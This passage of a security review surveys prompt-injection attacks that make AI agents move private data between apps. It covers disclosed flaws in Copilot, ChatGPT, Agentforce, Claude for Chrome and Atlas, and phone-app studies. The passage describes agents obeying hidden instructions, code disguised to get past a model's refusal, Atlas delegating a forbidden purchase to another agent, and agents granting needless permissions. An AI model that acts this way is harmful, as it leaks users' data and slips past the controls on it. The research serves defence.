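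The researchers then tested several defences against one version of the attack, in which the instructions were in the page's body, the link was direct and the secret was sent whole. The table shows the results of 30 runs for each defence.

| Defence | Runs with an attempted leak | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the developer's instructions to the model | 20 | 20 |
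| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and tags together | 17 | 17 |
| List of allowed web domains | 30 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0 | 0 |
| All of these together | 0 | 0 |

The warning reduced leaks by a third, and the tags made no difference unless the warning came with them. The list of allowed domains stopped every attempt, because the software enforced it whatever the model proposed. This is good evidence for putting controls outside the model, but some of the zeros in the table are stronger evidence than others. Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain that no sensible list would include, and they acknowledge that a real attacker might go through a compromised site that is on the list. The filter for suspicious addresses blocks any that contain certain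 words, and the paper's sample attack address contains one of them.

The filter for random-looking values had nothing to block, so the experiment did not test whether it works. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such values when a filter is active, but it's hard to see how a filter that acts only after the model proposes a request could affect whether the model proposes one. The low number of attempts under the word filter is hard to explain for the same reason.

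Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy by giving the model very few instructions and an explicit format for calling tools. They also put the secret directly in the model's input, so the agent never had to fetch it from another app. This skips the third of the four steps, so the 88.1% figure does not estimate how often an agent would complete a leak between two apps. They did not test larger models, but they argue that better instruction-following could make such models more vulnerable. A later section presents measurements on this question.

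### The comparison with request forgery

Web developers faced a similar problem long before AI agents. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, such as a request to change an account setting. The browser attaches the visitor's cookie, so the other site may treat the request as genuine. Hossen calls this the web's best-known confused deputy, because the cookie supplies the authority while another site controls how it is used. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) lists the usual protections. A site can put an unpredictable token in its own forms, check where a request came from, or restrict when browsers send its cookies.

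Trail of Bits describes a leak between sites through a browser agent as "functionally identical" to request forgery. Both misuse the user's authority in much the same way, but the usual protections against request forgery don't stop the agent. They rely on the forged request coming from somewhere other than the real site, whereas an agent opens the real site, loads the form with its token and submits it. Hossen points out that a check tying the request to the form therefore cannot distinguish the agent's request from the user's. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) observes that other browser safeguards, which require a user's action before some sensitive operations and display each site's address, also depend on a person performing every action and seeing every page.

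The comparison also understates what an attacker can gain. A site that forges a request usually cannot read the reply, because the browser rule described earlier, the same-origin policy, keeps websites separate. The attacker might change a setting but could not copy an inbox, which an agent can do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with AI agents and found that in several, the policy held only as long as the agent resisted prompt injection.

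Hossen considers clickjacking a closer match. In that attack, a malicious page loads a real site inside a disguised frame, so the visitor's own click lands on a real button. Sites can prevent this by blocking other pages from framing them, but that doesn't stop an agent that opens the page normally.

Lan and colleagues instead compare the attack to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a company's server to make a request on the attacker's behalf. The attacker normally has to control part of the request and know its format. With an agent, the attacker can describe the desired result in ordinary language and let the model compose the request, so the same text may work with many tools. Attacking an agent is less dependable, though, because the model may ignore the text on one attempt and follow it on the next.

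## What has been shown against real products, and what has happened to users?

Since 2023, security researchers have shown that outside text, and sometimes another program, can make widely used AI assistants move private data between apps. Vendors have fixed most of the flaws described here, but several in browser agents were still unfixed when researchers published them. There is much less evidence that criminals have taken anyone's data this way.

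### Assistants connected to mail and files

In March 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT call outside services through add-ons called plugins. That May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how a web page could use one plugin to reach data held by another. When the user asked ChatGPT to look at the page, text on it led ChatGPT to fetch one of the user's emails through a plugin connected to their mail, then send a summary to an outside site as part of a web address. The user had authorized both plugins. OpenAI retired plugins in 2024, but connectors now serve much the same purpose.

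In June 2023, Rehberger got data out of an assistant in Microsoft's Bing by having it display a web image. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, wrote more than two years later that the technique was still relevant. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, which the research group Aim Labs made public on 11 June 2025. The attacker only had to send an email. If the recipient later asked Copilot a question that brought the email into the model's input, text in the email could make Copilot use the recipient's own authority to collect private material from their mail and files and put it in an image's address. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had affected no customers.

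Itay Ravia, head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that EchoLeak was the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability that leaked data. People who found later flaws have used the term freely. It means the victim doesn't have to click a link or open the attacker's message, but usually still has to give the assistant some ordinary task.

ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware disclosed later in 2025, worked in a similar way against ChatGPT. According to Xcitium's *Critical Zero-Click Prompt-Injection Flaw Discovered in Claude Chrome Extension*, hidden text in an email reached ChatGPT through its Gmail connector and made it silently leak information. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so an employer watching its own network would have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published it.

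In 2026, the data security company Varonis found that an attacker could steer Copilot by getting a user to click a link to Copilot's own search page. The link contained the instructions, so the attacker didn't have to plant any text in the victim's mail. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the flaw, called SearchLeak, exposed emails, calendar entries, files in SharePoint and OneDrive, and security codes emailed by other services. Microsoft rated it critical and fixed it. Copilot received the text in the link as if the user had typed it, so labelling emails and web pages as untrusted would probably not have helped.

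### Company agents that read public forms

The assistants above each serve one person and respond to that person's requests. Companies also run agents that process whatever the public submits, and these can be easier for attackers to reach.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build such agents. In November 2025, Capsule Security reported a flaw in how these agents handled forms submitted through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. An outsider could submit a form containing text that made the agent look up customer records and email them to the outsider. Microsoft gave the flaw a number, CVE-2026-21520, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Capsule thought it highly unusual for a prompt injection in an agent platform to be given one, according to *After the identity fix*, an opinion piece by the engineer Nik Kale in SC Media. According to the catalogue record,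 as reproduced in STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026), the flaw had a severity of 7.5 out of 10, and an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by a user.

Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026, and Capsule published it in April. Claw Times, an anonymous news site, reported that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration". Kale says only that the patch closed one path for data to leave and did not fix the underlying problem. Kale's version seems more likely because the vulnerability record lists an official fix. Claw Times may just mean that other paths remain.

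Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for agents that work with a company's customer records, had a similar flaw. Many companies put a Salesforce form on their website for potential customers, and each submission becomes a record in the company's database. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Zenity's researchers hid instructions in a submission. When an agent later processed the record during routine work, it looked up other customers' company names and deal sizes.

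The data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the numerical address behind a website's name. Looking up a name sends it to whoever runs that domain, so a name containing private data reveals that data even if nobody visits the site. Zenity, which named the flaw SalesBleed, reported it in June 2026. Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September.

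Kale presents the Copilot Studio flaw as a modern version of Hardy's compiler, and the comparison works better here than for a personal assistant. The company's agent has a right to the customer database that the person filling in a public form lacks. If the submission starts the agent, the agent may not be acting for any employee. The outsider is then the closest thing to a user, much like Hardy's customer.

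### Browser agents

The most extensive demonstration involved Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's Claude read and operate pages in a user's browser. Zenity's *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that begins with hidden text in an email. When the user asks Claude to summarise their latest messages, Claude reads the hidden text and runs code in the browser, where the user is already logged in to Gmail. The code copies the inbox to Zenity's server, and Claude then gives the user the summary they asked for. The researchers disguised the code because Claude had refused to run openly harmful code.

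Zenity used the same opening to share every file in the user's Google Drive with an outside account. Changing the user's password would not have undone this. The researchers also used the browser agent to take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai, by requesting login or reset codes and collecting them from the victim's Gmail. The Claude.ai account gave them the victim's past chats and control of a second assistant, with access to every service the victim had linked to it.

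Claude for Chrome can ask for approval before it acts. Zenity says its mail attack also worked in this mode, because the tool that runs code did not require the user to approve the site. In the same mode, the attack on Google Drive required the user to approve a plan that listed Drive, though the plan looked reasonable. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* therefore overstates it a little by calling the whole chain "zero-click".

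Zenity first reported the attack on 27 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles security reports for companies. A month later, the report was closed as "informative", a label for reports that don't call for a fix. HackerOne closed a second report, on the account takeovers, as a duplicate, and Anthropic said it was ineligible for its disclosure programme. When Zenity published the research in August 2026, it said the weaknesses were still there.

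SecurityWeek also covers Zenity's work on Atlas, OpenAI's browser. A user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment under the post led Atlas to another page, and from there to WhatsApp's website, where it read the user's contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it. Atlas could use the list directly, so the attacker never needed a copy. A check for private data leaving the user's accounts might have missed this, since each message went to someone the user already knew.

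In a second demonstration, Atlas put goods in the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Atlas was not allowed to press the final purchase button, but the restriction didn't cover using other agents, so it asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. OpenAI acknowledged the report in January 2026, and the problem was still open in August. SecurityWeek sees no easy patch, because the browser is designed to do what the attack relies on, which is to read pages and act on them across the sites where the user is logged in.

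Perplexity's Comet browser had similar problems. According to CTech, Zenity used a calendar invitation to access local files, steal login details and compromise the user's password manager account. Exposing a password manager may be especially serious because it can hold the passwords to all the user's other accounts.

### When another program does the steering

Claude for Chrome has also had flaws that did not depend on a model mistaking text for instructions. The security company LayerX found one called ClaudeBleed. According to Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data*, it let another browser extension, even one with no special permissions, take control of Claude, steal private files and send emails. In May 2026, Anthropic responded by limiting outside programs to a fixed set of tasks, so that they could no longer give Claude arbitrary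 instructions.

Manifold Security, another security company, soon found a gap in that fix. The extension starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it never checks whether the click is real. Another extension can fake the click and make Claude act in the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. OffSeq, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, also lists Salesforce.

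According to IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026), Manifold reported the gap on 21 May, and it remained open through eight more versions. OffSeq lists it as still present on 7 July and says Anthropic was tracking it as part of a broader issue.

To carry out this attack, an extension must be able to run a script on claude.ai (The Hacker News, 2026), so Constantin overstates the danger in writing that any extension a user installs could do it. By default, the user also has to click an approval box before the task goes ahead. Manifold rates the flaw as high severity with that box in place and critical for users who have switched on "Act without asking". A fake click only starts a task, and to steal anything, the other extension would still need a way to collect what Claude had read.

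This is nearly the same as Hardy's case, because a program without access to the user's mail gets a program with access to open it. It also has an ordinary fix, since browsers can tell a real click from a simulated one. Training Claude to resist prompt injection would not help, because Claude is following Anthropic's own instructions.

### What the fixes changed

The table compares eight of these cases.

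| Case | What steered the agent | What the agent reached | Whose authority | How data left | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | An email | Mail and files | The user's | Image address | Fixed |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT (2025) | An email | Gmail | The user's | Web request from OpenAI's servers | Fixed |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2026) | A link the user clicked | Mail, calendar, files | The user's | To an outside party, through a chain of three weaknesses | Fixed |
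| CVE-2026-21520, Copilot Studio (2026) | A submitted form | Customer records | The company's | Email | Fixed |
| SalesBleed, Agentforce (2026) | A public web form | Customer records | The company's | DNS lookup | Fixed |
| Hidden email text, Claude for Chrome (2026) | An email | Gmail, Drive, other accounts | The user's | Web request, file sharing | Closed as "informative"; open in August |
| Fake click, Claude for Chrome (2026) | Another extension | Gmail, Docs, calendar | The user's | Not part of the flaw itself | Acknowledged; open in July |
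| Post comment, Atlas (2026) | A comment on X | WhatsApp contacts, Amazon account | The user's | Messages to contacts | Acknowledged; open in August |

Most of the completed fixes blocked one way for data to get out but left the agent with the same combination of access. For example, in 2025 researchers disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce that also started from Salesforce's public form. According to Willison, Salesforce kept a list of sites from which the agent's replies could load images, and one domain on the list had expired. The researchers registered it and received customers' data in their server logs. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control called Trusted URLs, meant to keep the agent from producing links to unapproved sites.

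In April 2026, Capsule disclosed another Agentforce flaw alongside the Copilot Studio one. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default when an agent takes actions by email. Five months later, SalesBleed used DNS to get past Trusted URLs, and Salesforce fixed that too. Over a year, Salesforce addressed leaks through image links, unconfirmed emails and DNS lookups, but its customers' agents could still read strangers' submissions and query the customer database.

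Anthropic responded to ClaudeBleed by limiting who could send instructions to the Claude for Chrome extension. It took the same approach to fixing a separate flaw, described by Xcitium, in which the extension accepted messages from too wide a range of web addresses. Neither change reduced the number of accounts Claude could reach if malicious instructions still got through.

Vendors have good reason to work this way. An agent that sorts sales enquiries has to read what strangers write, and it is more useful if it can also look up existing customers. Removing either kind of access would take away much of the reason to buy it. Closing a channel also helps, because an attacker must then find another. The weakness of the approach is that an attacker needs only one channel the vendor has missed.

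Vendors could still reduce the agent's access without giving up the product. Zenity's researchers wrote instructions asking for company names and deal sizes, but Poireault quotes them as saying they could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts. The agent rarely needs all of that to process one enquiry. A narrower query tool would not have stopped SalesBleed, but it would have reduced the amount of data an attacker could steal.

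The vendors also disagree about whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft gave the Copilot Studio flaw a public number and a severity score, so customers could look it up and check that it had been dealt with. The reports on Claude for Chrome got neither a number nor a fix, even though Zenity's demonstration reached more of the victim's accounts. Anthropic's position makes more sense if one treats the model's susceptibility as a known product limitation rather than a bug. Zenity also says that no single bug is the root cause. Gavish (2026), writing on behalf of Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". That may well be true, but customers still need to know which attacks work against the version they have installed.

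### How far to trust the discoverers

Nearly everyone who found these flaws works for a company that sells protection against them. Zenity, for example, found SalesBleed in Agentforce and sells a product for Agentforce. CTech reports that Zenity announced $125 million in new funding in the same week as its browser research.

The commercial interest of the companies that reported these attacks is little reason to doubt that the attacks worked. Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce repaired the flaws, which suggests they were real, and Zenity's account of the Claude attack is detailed enough for Anthropic to check. Commercial interest has more effect on how the reporting companies present a finding. They choose alarming names, and they publish the attempt that succeeded without saying how many failed. A demonstration therefore shows that a leak is possible in a given product, but not how often the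 same text would work on another day or against another user.

### Evidence of criminal use

The Instagram takeovers through Meta's support assistant are the clearest case here of an AI system harming real people by misusing its authority, but the assistant did not carry data from one app to another. None of the demonstrations above has a confirmed victim.

The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, says that the Copilot Studio and Agentforce flaws were "exploited in practice", but it probably describes a researcher's demonstration rather than an attack. The entry's summary is AI-generated, describes flaws that Capsule discovered, and doesn't mention anyone who lost data. Microsoft's record marks the Copilot Studio flaw as not exploited.

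The broadest survey of what attackers are trying to do comes from Google, which published a search of the public web in April 2026. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They used Gemini to assess whether each passage was out of place, then checked the results by hand. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the rest were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to keep AI systems away.

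Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and they were less sophisticated than the attacks researchers had already published. Its example is a site owner's experiment. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the number of pages, so the absolute increase may be small. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

The survey provides good evidence about ordinary web pages but little about the attacks described above. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, including X, where Zenity planted its comment for Atlas. It also contains no private emails, calendar invitations or submitted forms, where most of the other demonstrations began. An attacker who wants one company's customer records has no reason to post instructions on a public page and wait for the right agent to read them.

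Security companies have found more serious attempts on the web since then. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten live examples collected by the company Forcepoint, whose aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to access online services. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, also documents injections found on live sites. These findings show intent, but not that an agent obeyed or that anyone lost money. Payment fraud may also interest criminals more than moving somebody's files between apps.

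There is also a small market in attack tools. In its July 2026 report *Notes from Underground*, the security company Proofpoint describes sellers on closed criminal forums who advertise software for planting instructions in emails, documents and calendar invitations. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, puts the starting price of some services at about $150 a month. Proofpoint also documented tests of a PDF meant to make an agent find spreadsheets and send them out, the kind of leak researchers have demonstrated. Several of the techniques were still experimental, and Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using them widely. Advertisements are also fairly weak evidence, since criminals sometimes sell one another tools that don't work.

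By late 2026, there was good evidence that criminals were interested in these attacks and were trying some of them, but very little evidence that they had succeeded in taking private data across apps. The lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because in several demonstrations the user received a normal answer, which would give a victim little reason to complain. Vendors are better placed to look because they can search their own logs for the requests that a known attack produces. Microsoft's statements about EchoLeak and the Copilot Studio flaw are therefore more informative than silence, although they cover only two products and the attacks Microsoft knew to look for.

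## How can a phone app get contacts and other apps' data through an agent?

On a phone, an app that the user installed and asked an agent to use can steer that agent. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Asked for My Data?*, tested apps that present another app's private data as necessary for the user's task. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check on a refund in a shopping app. The refund page requires "contact verification" before it will show the result, and gives instructions for completing it with the phone's contacts. Phones isolate apps from one another, so the shopping app cannot open the contacts without permission, but the agent can open them.

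The shopping app's page specifies which data the agent must provide, which app holds it and where to put it. The shopping app then withholds the refund status until it receives the data, so the page stays blocked if the agent tries to skip the step. The rest of the app can work normally, and its developer doesn't need control over the agent, the contacts app or the phone's operating system.

This differs from an injected email in a way that matters for defences. Handing over a phone number here gets the user their refund status, because the developer arranged it that way, whereas forwarding a contract to a stranger does nothing for the user's task. The agent may correctly attribute the demand to the shopping app, not to its user, and still comply because the task seems to need it. Legitimate apps often require similar information, such as an order number that the customer has to look up in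 an email.

### Three ways to hand over a contact

Wu and colleagues name three ways the shopping app can ask for the contact. In agent-mediated data reconstruction, the app tells the agent to open Contacts, read a number, come back and type it into a form. In native-channel delivery, it tells the agent to open the contact, tap "Share" and choose the shopping app as the recipient. In authority acquisition, it tells the agent to tap a button and then tap "Allow" when the prompt for access to contacts appears.

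| What the agent does | What the app gets | How long the app has access |
|---|---|---|
| Retypes a number | That number, plus anything else the agent reads and enters | One transfer |
| Shares a contact card | The name and number, plus anything else on the card | One transfer |
| Allows access to contacts | Up to the whole address book | Until someone withdraws the permission or the phone resets it |

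Retyping exposes only what the agent can see, but that can include a bank balance or a list of payments, and an agent that visits several pages can combine information from them. Sharing can expose things the agent never looked at, because the phone delivers the whole item. Granting a permission gives the broadest access of the three, because the app can then read the data without the agent, even after the user's task has ended.

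The difference in duration matters less than it appears to in the table. An app can copy an entire address book moments after it gets permission, and withdrawing permission later doesn't delete the app's copy. Lasting access mainly lets the app also collect contacts the user saves or changes afterwards.

### Narrower access to contacts

Android's standard contacts permission covers the whole address book. Google lists an "Only this time" option for location, the microphone and the camera, but not for contacts. Android also resets the permissions of apps that have not been used for a few months, but this does not affect apps in regular use.

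Android 17 added a contact picker that gives apps narrower access. According to Google's *Android Contact Picker*, the user selects particular contacts and the app gets temporary access to the details it requested, such as phone numbers. In April 2026, Google announced a policy, scheduled for 27 January 2027, that lets apps built for Android 17 or later request the broad permission only if the picker is not enough for their core functions. On iPhones, according to Apple's *Accessing the contact store*, a person can similarly give an app full access or limit it to selected contacts, and the system remembers the decision until the person changes it in Settings.

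These options reduce how much a steered agent can give away, but an agent that can tap "Allow" can probably also tap names in a list. The Android picker limits a user to 50 contacts by default and 100 at most. The phone deletes the picker's session data after about a day, but Google expects apps to save their own copy immediately.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, data leaked about as often when the app was given access only to selected items, such as particular contacts, photos or files, as when it was given access to a whole category. On Android, the attack success rates were 93.4% for selected items and 94.6% for whole categories. On the iPhone, both were 94.4%.

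### How the researchers tested it

Wu and colleagues reduced 103 entries in the official documentation for Android, iOS and HarmonyOS (Huawei's operating system) to 11 categories of private data: apps' own data, contacts, calendars, photos and videos, audio, documents, location, health records, motion and body sensors, text messages and call logs. They tested text messages and call logs only on Android. They then combined the categories with the three patterns and kept only the routes that exist on each system, which gave 83 scenarios: 22 for retyping, 27 for sharing and 34 for permissions.

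The researchers ran the scenarios on three phones, one for each operating system, using nine agent frameworks whose code is on GitHub. A framework is the software that connects a model to the phone. They ran each framework with five models on every operating system it supported and repeated each combination five times, for 14,650 trials in total. Every trial began with an ordinary request, such as checking the status of an application, and ended after 30 steps or ten minutes if the agent hadn't finished.

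The researchers placed known values in the source app and counted an attack as successful only if the agent went beyond the user's request and those values reached the malicious app. In attacks that sought permissions, the app also had to use its new access to read the data. A run still counted as a success if the agent leaked the data and then failed to finish the user's task.

The malicious app got the data in 13,835 trials, or 94.44%. Success rates were almost equal across the three patterns and across the three operating systems, but varied more between models. For every pairing of framework and operating system, the rate was between 92.5% and 96.4%.

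| Model | Retyping | Sharing | Permission | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.8% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% | 92.7% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 98.7% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80.4% | 83.6% | 81.3% | 81.8% |

### Why attempts failed

Agents rejected the demand in 357 of the 14,650 trials, or 2.4%. They stated a refusal in 274 and cancelled or denied an operation in 83, of which 73 involved permissions. In the other 458 of the 815 failed trials, more than half, the agent ran out of steps or got stuck repeating the same actions.

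Gemini produced 534 of the failures. Wu and colleagues suggest that it may have stronger training against untrusted instructions on the screen, but that can explain only some of its failures. Even if every refusal and cancellation in the study was Gemini's, it must have got stuck in at least 177 trials. A model that becomes better at operating phones might leak more data because it would get stuck less often.

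To see which part of the attack mattered, the researchers took 391 scenario-and-model combinations in which one framework, Open-AutoGLM, had leaked the private data and reran them with parts of the attack removed. With the page still blocked but no explanation of what to do, the agent leaked the data in 1.8% of runs. With the explanation but no block, it leaked the data in 51.9% of runs, even though it could have finished the task without doing so.

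Putting the explanation in an image instead of text worked in 94.4% of cases. The comparison figure for text is 100% only because the researchers selected cases in which text had already worked. Some of those would likely have failed on a second attempt, so the difference between image and text is probably smaller than it looks.

### Why defences stopped permissions but not retyping

Wu and colleagues then tested five defences that act on the agent's decisions. They used Open-AutoGLM with all five models and ran each scenario once per model, for a total of 415 runs per defence.

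In the first, the user's own request limited the agent to the current app's existing data and permissions, and barred it from granting other permissions or taking personal data from other apps. In the second, the developer gave the agent background on security principles and instructed it to stay within the user's task and use only the data and permissions it needed. The third combined the two.

The other defences checked the agent's actions. Task Alignment, adapted from a system called Task Shield, checks whether an operation is consistent with the user's task. Task Scope, adapted from Progent (described in a later section), blocks any data transfer that the task doesn't permit. The table shows the share of runs in which the app still got the data.

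| Defence | Retyping | Sharing | Permission | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55% | 93.33% | 94.71% | 94.22% |
| Limit in the user's request | 76.36% | 73.33% | 14.71% | 50.12% |
| Developer's instruction | 91.82% | 94.07% | 94.12% | 93.49% |
| Both | 67.27% | 71.85% | 20.00% | 49.40% |
| Task Alignment | 94.55% | 93.33% | 44.12% | 73.49% |
| Task Scope | 80.00% | 81.48% | 44.12% | 65.78% |

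The developer's instruction barely helped, probably because it left the model to decide what the task needed. The app had, in a sense, made the data necessary by withholding the result. The user's limit nearly halved the leaks by ruling out whole kinds of operation, whether or not the task needed them. Its effect varied widely between models, cutting the attack's success rate from 77.1% to 18.1% with Gemini but only from 98.8% to 67.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

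About three quarters of that improvement came from permissions. Retyping and sharing made up 88% of the leaks that remained under the user's limit. The limit prohibited taking data from other apps as clearly as it prohibited granting permissions, so its wording can't explain the gap. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the operations themselves. Granting a permission explicitly authorizes access, whereas retyping a number means reading a screen and filling in a form, which phone agents do routinely, and the malicious app presents both steps as part of the task.

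The results for Task Alignment support this explanation. The check stopped more than half of the permission grants but no additional cases of retyping or sharing. Checking whether an action fits the task gives little basis for blocking an action that the app requires to finish the task. Siu and colleagues' framework, described in the first section, has a similar weakness, because one of its clauses permits an outside source whenever the action serves the user's objective.

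The user's limit protects contacts more than its overall figure suggests, because a permission can expose the whole address book, while retyping might expose one number. It is less useful for a bank balance, which leaks through retyping or sharing because no permission gives an app access to it. The limit would also block much of what people want from a phone agent, such as copying an address from a message into a taxi app. The published results count leaks but not the legitimate tasks that each defence would prevent.

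### Hiding the screen from the agent

The researchers also tested controls that hide a source app's content from the agent, so that the agent can't retype it. One control blocks screenshots of the app, and another filters the structured description of the screen that accessibility services provide. The researchers tested each control alone and both together. Only the app that holds the data can turn these controls on, so the test was limited to source apps that the researchers had built. It used GPT-5.6 Luna with all nine frameworks and left out permissions, because an app that has been granted access can get the data without the agent seeing it.

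Blocking screenshots cut leaks from 98.5% to 54.0%. Filtering the structured description had no effect, and the two together did no better than blocking screenshots alone. The average conceals large differences between the phones:

- On HarmonyOS, blocking screenshots stopped all 40 attempts.
- On Android, 40 of 90 attempts still succeeded.
- On the iPhone, nothing changed, and 68 of 70 attempts succeeded. The control there responds to screen recording and mirroring but does not generally prevent individual screenshots.

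The Android figure is exactly four ninths, as one would expect if four of the nine frameworks had another way to read the screen and the other five did not, although an average can't prove this. Wu and colleagues do say that frameworks can get the same content through different channels. Agents that read a phone's data by command line, like those Gu and colleagues tested, wouldn't need the screen.

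Hiding content from an agent also limits what it can do for its user. An agent that can't see a bank balance can't report it, and Wu and colleagues note that blocking every channel would prevent legitimate tasks that depend on the data. The perfect result on HarmonyOS suggests the same problem. Half the scenarios there involved sharing, which only requires the agent to find the right item and press a button. If blocking screenshots stopped those too, the agent probably could no longer use the page at all.

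### How far the results apply

The 94.44% figure is the success rate of an attack the researchers designed, in scenarios they kept because a route for the data existed. It does not measure the risk to an ordinary user, who would first have to install a malicious app and then ask an agent to use it. Wu and colleagues scanned only the malicious apps they had built, so the study provides no evidence about whether anyone has released such an app.

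The researchers also built the source apps for the tests on apps' own data, but they used the phones' real system apps for the other categories. Three further demonstrations used well-known apps as sources. An agent copied the details of a payment from Alipay into the malicious app, shared a Google Keep note containing travel dates, a home address and a phone number, and gave the malicious app access to Google Contacts. These demonstrations show that the method does not depend on a specially prepared source, though each is a single example.

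Four security scanners, including VirusTotal, flagged none of the malicious apps that they could examine. This is unsurprising because the apps contain only ordinary forms, permission requests and sharing functions, and the agent carries out the rest of the attack. The researchers did not submit the apps to an app store, where a human reviewer might question why a shopping app asks to see a customer's bank balance before discussing a refund.

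All nine agents were open frameworks, and the assistants that phone makers install may behave differently. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed a different set of nine phone agents, including some from phone makers, in *From Assistants to Adversaries*. They found that phone makers' agents tend to follow fixed, hand-written workflows and use the model mainly to interpret the request. Some also ask the user to confirm sensitive steps. Such an agent might have no workflow for fetching a stranger's "contact verification".

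Such agents were still vulnerable to an installed app that interfered with the screen instead of making demands in its own pages. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, all nine agents failed against pop-ups and against invisible layers placed over other apps. These results date from May 2025, and the makers may have changed their products since.

Several models in the 2026 study, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, are smaller than their makers' best models. Larger models might recognize the demand more often, or they might instead complete it more reliably. A later section covers the evidence.

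The tests of defences are the weakest part of the study. Each used only one framework or one model, and the two task checks were adapted from Task Shield and Progent, which were designed for agents that call named tools with stated values. Such calls are easier to check than a series of taps, so the poor results for retyping do not show how Task Shield or Progent would perform on the agents they were designed for.

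### Oversharing without an attacker

Agents also reveal more than they need to even when nobody is trying to steal data. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 300 harmless tasks in ten mock apps, such as booking a doctor or ordering food. Some of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were larger than those in the study above. The apps recorded everything an agent typed into a form, even if the agent deleted the entry or never submitted it.

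The most common failure was filling in optional personal details, such as a date of birth, that the task did not require. Some apps also had a box for re-entering a phone number the agent had already given, for example to get "priority scheduling". In the food-delivery app, agents left such boxes empty only about 40% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 finished the most tasks (82.8%), but it finished only 47.2% while also meeting the researchers' privacy threshold. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored highest on that combined measure, at 47.6%.

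This helps explain why agents gave data to a malicious app about half the time when they could have skipped the request. An empty field may be enough to get an agent to fill it in. Tang and colleagues state that their test does not cover wider leaks between apps, so it can't show whether the larger models would have opened Contacts to get a number for the form.

A second study, *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), interrupted 67 ordinary Android tasks with permission pop-ups. Some asked for access that the task needed, and others for access that it did not, such as a clock app asking for contacts so that people could share alarms. The table shows how often four models pressed "Allow". The short reminder asked the agent to consider whether the task required the permission, and the step-by-step instruction told it to deny anything not strictly necessary.

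| Model | Unneeded access, no reminder | Unneeded, short reminder | Unneeded, step-by-step | Needed access, no reminder | Needed, short reminder | Needed, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 56.1% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 52.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 74.2% | 68.2% | 27.9% |
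| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 34.9% | 16.2% |

The step-by-step instruction almost eliminated unneeded grants but also blocked most of the needed ones for every model except Qwen. The short reminder was a much better tradeoff for Gemini and Qwen.

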